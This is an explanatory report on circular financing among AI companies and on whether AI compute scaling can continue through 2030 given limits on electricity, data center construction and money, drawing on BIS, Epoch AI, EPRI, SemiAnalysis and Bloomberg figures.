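Oracle's contract with OpenAI still stood in 2026, and Oracle depended on it heavily. Oracle had $638 billion of contracted work still to deliver, according to Lee, about half of it for OpenAI. On July 9, the rating agency S&P Global lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest rating above junk. S&P expected Oracle to spend $90–95 billion on equipment and buildings in fiscal 2027, leaving it $42 billion short of covering its spending from its own operations.

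Oracle has to borrow and build years before it receives most of the money. S&P was concerned that OpenAI might not be able to pay, which would leave Oracle with data center leases it can't cancel. So a signed contract is not necessarily safer than a letter of intent like Nvidia's, since Nvidia could shrink its $100 billion plan when circumstances changed.

In its results for the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia announced that it would work more closely with CoreWeave to speed up construction of more than 5 gigawatts of CoreWeave's AI data centers by 2030. The AMD deal will take longer to judge, since the number of shares OpenAI receives depends on how many chips it installs.

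Other companies have since copied both kinds of deal. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's investment could pay for at most a sixth of that purchase, but the two investments together could pay for up to half.

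In September 2026 the cloud company Akamai gave warrants to a customer, much as AMD had. Anthropic agreed to buy $11.6 billion of services over seven years and received the right to buy about 5% of Akamai, according to Lee. Warrants for about 2% come with the contract, and Anthropic gets warrants for about another 1% for each further $3 billion it spends.

### How much AI investment is circular?

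BIS Bulletin 137, published in October 2026 and summarized by Lee, tried to measure this across 1,246 AI companies and 972 investments from 2021 to 2025. It found that 55.2% of the investment in AI companies came from other AI companies.

That is much higher than the circular share, because one AI company can invest in another without selling it anything. The researchers found that only 46.4% of investments between AI companies, measured by value, were between companies that also had a supply relationship. If the 55.2% is also measured by value, about 26% of the money invested in AI companies (55.2% × 46.4%) was circular in the sense that Bloomberg meant. Measured by number of deals, only 16.1% of investments between AI companies were circular, so the circular deals were much larger on average than the others.

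A quarter is still a large share, but the result depends on which companies count as AI companies. When a large technology company invests its profits from advertising or office software, that money comes from outside AI, even if a researcher classes the company as an AI company. The data also end in 2025, before Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee.

The BIS had already warned about circular financing in June, in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). It wrote that such arrangements account for "a sizeable share of sector-wide financing and forward revenue", and objected that companies disclose little about the terms, so lenders may not notice if a borrower has pledged the same asset more than once. But its chart of circular financing has some of the same weaknesses as Bloomberg's, because it adds up announced commitments over several years.

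The report expresses more concern than *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, which concluded that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". Bulletins give their authors' own views, so the difference may not reflect a change of position, but AI companies also took on much more debt between the two publications.

### Are the deals creating false demand?

Smith separates two fears about circular deals: that they inflate revenue and so mislead investors, and that they tie the companies' fortunes together.

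The extreme case of inflated revenue is round-tripping, in which, for example, two startups secretly agree to buy advertising from each other so that both report higher sales, though neither has earned anything. The practice is illegal but happened occasionally during the dot-com boom. Smith contrasts it with vendor financing, in which a supplier helps a customer pay for something it actually wants. Companies that buy AI chips generally use them to train models or serve customers, so most of the deals on Bloomberg's chart look like vendor financing. But a legal, openly announced deal can still make demand look stronger than it is. Smith quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who saw the circular flows as a possible warning sign because companies were adding capacity so quickly.

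Suppliers can have ordinary business reasons to invest in their customers. The BIS researchers acknowledge that such investments can steady demand for an expensive product and let the supplier learn early how the customer plans to grow. Both would help Nvidia, which needs to order parts long before it sells the finished chips.

Nvidia also argues that the demand is real. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Estrada (2026) called this the toughest rebuttal yet to people who see a bubble. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia attributed growth at smaller cloud firms, such as CoreWeave, to demand from businesses, startups, governments and the largest cloud companies.

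High sales alone can't settle the question, because vendor financing also raises sales. Telecom equipment makers grew quickly until their customers ran out of money. Nvidia's customers include AI startups, some of which it funds. Lee points out that Nvidia's filings don't show how much revenue comes from customers it has invested in or guaranteed.

The filings allow a rough upper limit on how much of Nvidia's own money came back to it through chip sales. Its stakes in other companies, public and private, grew by $58.8 billion between late January and late July, from $35.1 billion to $93.9 billion. Its revenue was $68.1 billion in the quarter before that period and $96.2 billion in the period's last quarter, so it probably took in at least $160 billion over the six months. Even if the whole $58.8 billion had been new cash that customers immediately spent on Nvidia chips, it would have paid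 for a little over a third of sales. The true share must be much lower, because part of the increase came from rising share prices and customers had other things to pay for. This estimate excludes chips bought with money that customers were able to borrow because of Nvidia's support.

Nvidia's own money funds only a minority of its chip sales, so the fear of inflated revenue looks exaggerated in its case. The fear that the companies could fail together is better founded, because OpenAI is a customer of Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent on data centers, Nvidia would lose the value of its OpenAI shares and perhaps have to pay on its guarantee, and all four would lose sales at once. According to Lee, the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned in September 2026 that circular arrangements could increase losses if AI disappoints.

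Real demand today doesn't rule this out either. The BIS argues that shortages encourage companies to reserve capacity years ahead under long contracts, which leaves them more exposed if demand later falls short. Paulo Carvao, a Harvard researcher who worked in technology in the late 1990s, said in Bloomberg's article that today's AI companies have real products and customers, unlike many dot-com startups, but that their spending is "still outpacing monetization".

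In August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The companies had not yet signed final agreements. If they do, the financing will be less circular because Nvidia will provide a smaller share of it, but outside investors will bear more of the losses if AI companies can't pay.

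## How long can AI scaling last on this evidence?

For more than a decade, AI developers have trained their leading models with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, or compute, a practice known as scaling. Bloomberg's reports on strained grids and fragile financing support the conclusion that developers may have to add compute more slowly. They don't show that scaling is about to end, because a late substation or a failed bond sale delays a data center without indicating when growth will stop.

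AI scaling probably won't continue at its present rate into the 2030s. A shortage of money is more likely than a shortage of electricity to slow it, and models could keep improving even after it slows.

### How much power would scaling need?

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. A training run is the computation that produces one model. EPRI's white paper on the forecast, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), put the largest runs at that time at 100 to 150 megawatts.

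Power grows more slowly than compute, because chips become more efficient and developers spread the work over a longer period:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

If compute grows 4.2 times in a year, efficiency 1.4 times and the length of training runs 1.15 times, power grows 2.6 times. The forecast's range is 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Longer runs reduce the power needed, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027. They will then have to use more chips at once, which takes more power, or accept slower growth in compute.

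The white paper expected xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis to draw 300 megawatts by fall 2025. The table starts from that figure and shows the effect of delays, in gigawatts:

| Year | Doubling every year | The same, one year late | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2026 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2027 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2028 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2029 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
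| 2030 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

A single one-year delay halves the figure for 2030, but the developer still reaches 9.6 GW in 2031. If every project takes 50% longer, the shortfall keeps growing. Reports of delays therefore matter most if they show that construction is slowing in general.

The largest sites don't show this yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites were approaching a gigawatt by November 2026, ahead of the table's fastest column. Developers can also split a training run between sites, as Google DeepMind already has, so the biggest run doesn't have to fit on one campus.

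EPRI's white paper also forecast that the capacity of all US AI data centers would rise from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030, or about 58% a year. The starting figure looks too low, because Epoch later estimated worldwide AI capacity at 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, and the forecast assumed that the US has half. Starting from 15 GW, US capacity would need to grow only about 27% a year to reach 50 GW. But the forecast describes what developers would need if trends continued, and does not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power.

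BloombergNEF has been more cautious about AI. Bloomberg's *What AI Bubble?* (2025) reports that in December 2025 it raised its forecast of demand from US data centers of all kinds to 106 GW by 2035, 36% more than its April forecast. It expected AI to account for close to 40% of data center capacity by then, up from about 12%. Forty percent of 106 GW is about 42 GW, less than EPRI's figure for 2030. Most of the increase came from early-stage projects, which developers are the most likely to delay or drop. A later Bloomberg story gives a forecast of 194 GW for 2035, 83% higher, so neither forecast can be treated as firm.

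### Can AI companies buy their way past the grid?

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch expected power to limit training runs before chip supply did. By December 2025, it was arguing that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", because companies that spend so much on chips can afford to pay extra for electricity.

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, shows why. EPRI gives its planned capacity as 1.2 GW, and Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) puts its expected cost at well over $40 billion. If the owner spreads $40 billion over five years, the site costs $8 billion a year before electricity. Running constantly, it would use 10.5 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $530 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. If the price of electricity tripled, the owner's total annual cost would rise by only about 12%. Leaving the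 site idle for six months would waste $4 billion, so it makes sense to pay a great deal for power that arrives sooner.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers. That is a problem of equipment and permits, which takes longer to solve with money. High-power transformers took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take up to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg article.

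Developers with enough cash pay to get equipment sooner. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, write that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly put down 10–15% in advance to hold a place in line. But until manufacturers open new factories, speeding up one buyer's delivery usually delays another's. Epoch's argument therefore applies better to the few companies training the largest models than to the industry as a whole.

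Building a private power plant doesn't always avoid the wait either. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe a data center in New Mexico that Oracle planned to power with its own gas turbines. When the turbines ran into trouble with air permits, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which also need gas. The state then refused a right-of-way for the gas pipeline, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expected 2029.

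Private plants could not easily replace the grid nationally either. Data centers used about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. In *A 'mismatch in timing'*, Arshad (2026) reports the insurance broker Howden's estimate that, at current growth rates, data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid to keep to that share through 2030. That is about 110 GW, and Howden thinks it is unlikely to happen.

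### Are half of US data centers late?

By spring 2026, several news outlets were reporting that developers had delayed or canceled half of the US data centers planned for that year. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg used data from Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks energy projects. Developers had scheduled about 12 GW of data center capacity to open in the US in 2026, but only about a third was under construction.

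Sightline Climate (2026) counted data centers larger than 50 megawatts worldwide and found that at least 16 GW, in about 140 projects, was due to open in 2026. About 5 GW was under construction, and developers had only announced the other 11 GW. Because construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline predicted that 30–50% of the capacity would not open by the end of the year.

So "half" was the top of a forecast range for delays. Sightline knew of only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Growth could still speed up even if half of the 16 GW were late, because the other half would be about a third more than the record of nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025.

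Knuhtsen and colleagues think the count is wrong. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that many of the late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW campus, with the first 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centers that the largest North American cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other firms build to rent out.

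SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it has a reason to disparage Sightline's. Still, announcements are a poor guide to how much gets built. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, mostly for data centers, in a state whose record demand is about 85 GW.

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) covers a July report by a firm called Currence, in which Sightline's figures also appear. The totals are identical, so the report repeats Sightline's count and doesn't confirm it.

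Two later figures have similar limits. In October, the Financial Times reported that developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to get approval for at least 47 large US projects that year, according to the Korean news site iNews24. A project that opens six months late counts the same as one that never opens, and the figure doesn't show how much capacity is involved. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in November the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk after the midterm elections. That is almost four times the capacity EPRI expected all US AI data centers to have in 2030, so much of it would probably never have opened anyway.

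The elections are still a good reason to expect more delays. Arshad reports that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues could reasonably dismiss local bans because the bans mostly covered places with little construction. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. Orennia finds the greatest exposure in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where a ban would matter much more.

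### Who pays for the growth?

An AI developer has to cover its spending from revenue, savings, or new money from investors and lenders. It can lose money for years if investors expect enough profit later, but the larger its losses, the more investors it has to convince.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have annual revenue of $40 billion and costs of about $84 billion. If revenue then tripled every year while costs doubled, the annual loss would rise from $44 billion to $48 billion and turn into a profit the year after. If revenue only doubled each year, as costs did, the loss would reach $88 billion in the first year and $176 billion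 in the second.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, which put it close to the better path. But its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, but a company with these costs can't go long without revenue growth.

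Anthropic's revenue has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. In the third quarter, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its annualized revenue in May was already enough to cover that spending, though not necessarily its other costs.

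The price of compute is further evidence that demand is real. The hourly rent for an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. If developers had built far more data centers than anyone wanted to use, rents should have fallen. Anthropic also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus and part of a second data center.

The largest technology companies can pay for much of the growth themselves. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $650 billion in 2026. But Epoch notes that capital spending already takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction and has been growing about 70% a year. Unless profits grow almost as fast, these companies will soon have to borrow much more.

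Borrowing is getting harder for weaker companies. iNews24 reports that CoreWeave lost 23.6% of its market value in one week in October 2026 and that some of its bonds traded at distressed prices. SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's Ohio data center, was among the companies that put off plans to sell shares to the public. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, adds that the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds passed 16%. At that rate, borrowing another $10 billion would cost $1.6 billion a year in interest.

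Minevich also cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. If it comes from market prices, as such estimates usually do, it is probably too high, because investors demand extra return for taking risks. A default wouldn't destroy CoreWeave's data centers, and its creditors would want someone to keep renting them. CoreWeave expected to have 1.7 GW in use at the end of 2026, a small part of the world's AI capacity. The greater danger to scaling is that after a default, lenders would refuse to finance other companies' new sites, especially since so many of them are tied together by circular deals.

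### Why growth must slow even without a crash

Scaling at the present rate would become unaffordable even if investors stayed enthusiastic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown five times a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year. Spending 70% more each year on chips that deliver 49% more performance per dollar would produce about that much growth (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5).

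Leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of what was operating at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years.

The limit on training could come sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that the largest training runs each used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute. If these runs grew twice as fast as the total, that share would double every year and reach 20% by 2028. Several developers can't all train at that scale while serving customers and running experiments.

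After that, the whole industry would have to grow as fast as its leaders. To quadruple compute every year while chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, it would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year. Epoch supposes AI capital spending might be $1 trillion in 2027, a little under 1% of world output. Spending would then have to reach about $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion, roughly 7% of today's world output, in 2029. Epoch concludes that this would be possible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

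An earlier essay by Epoch AI gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Investors prefer to fund one stage and see what it earns before deciding about the next. Larger stages take longer because they require new data centers, then power plants and eventually chip factories. The essay estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030 to around 2035. The delay could be shorter, since xAI built Colossus in 122 days.

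The slowdown might already have begun without outsiders noticing. Epoch acknowledges that it has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, so its figure of five times a year relies heavily on older models.

If spending stayed flat, a 49% annual improvement in chips would still let the industry buy 3.3 times as much compute in the third year as it does now. Even if a financial crisis halved spending, developers would keep adding to the compute they already had, as long as they could pay to run it.

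### Smaller gains from larger models

Scaling could also end because it stops working. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller gains from larger models. If that had continued, companies would have had little reason to build multi-gigawatt data centers.

Progress sped up instead. Two months before the article, OpenAI had released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall model ability, has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bloomberg may have been right that the old method was yielding less, but this was a poor forecast for AI as a whole. Reasoning also gave developers new uses for compute, because models improve with more training on reasoning and with more time to work on each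 answer.

Better algorithms can also raise capability without more compute. EPRI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models with around 10% of the compute that similarly capable American models needed. Suppose compute grows fivefold in a year and better algorithms make each unit twice as useful. The effect is the same as having ten times as much compute. If compute growth then slows to twofold a year but algorithms improve fourfold, the combined effect is still eightfold.

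Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI that helps researchers do their work. METR would not be surprised if the models were improving only 1.3 times as fast as before, or as much as 3 times as fast, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

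Better algorithms may not make up for a long shortage of compute. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scaling. AI systems that help with research use compute too. A developer that could no longer add compute would have to divide what it had among experiments, training and paying customers, and giving customers less would reduce the revenue it needed to buy more.
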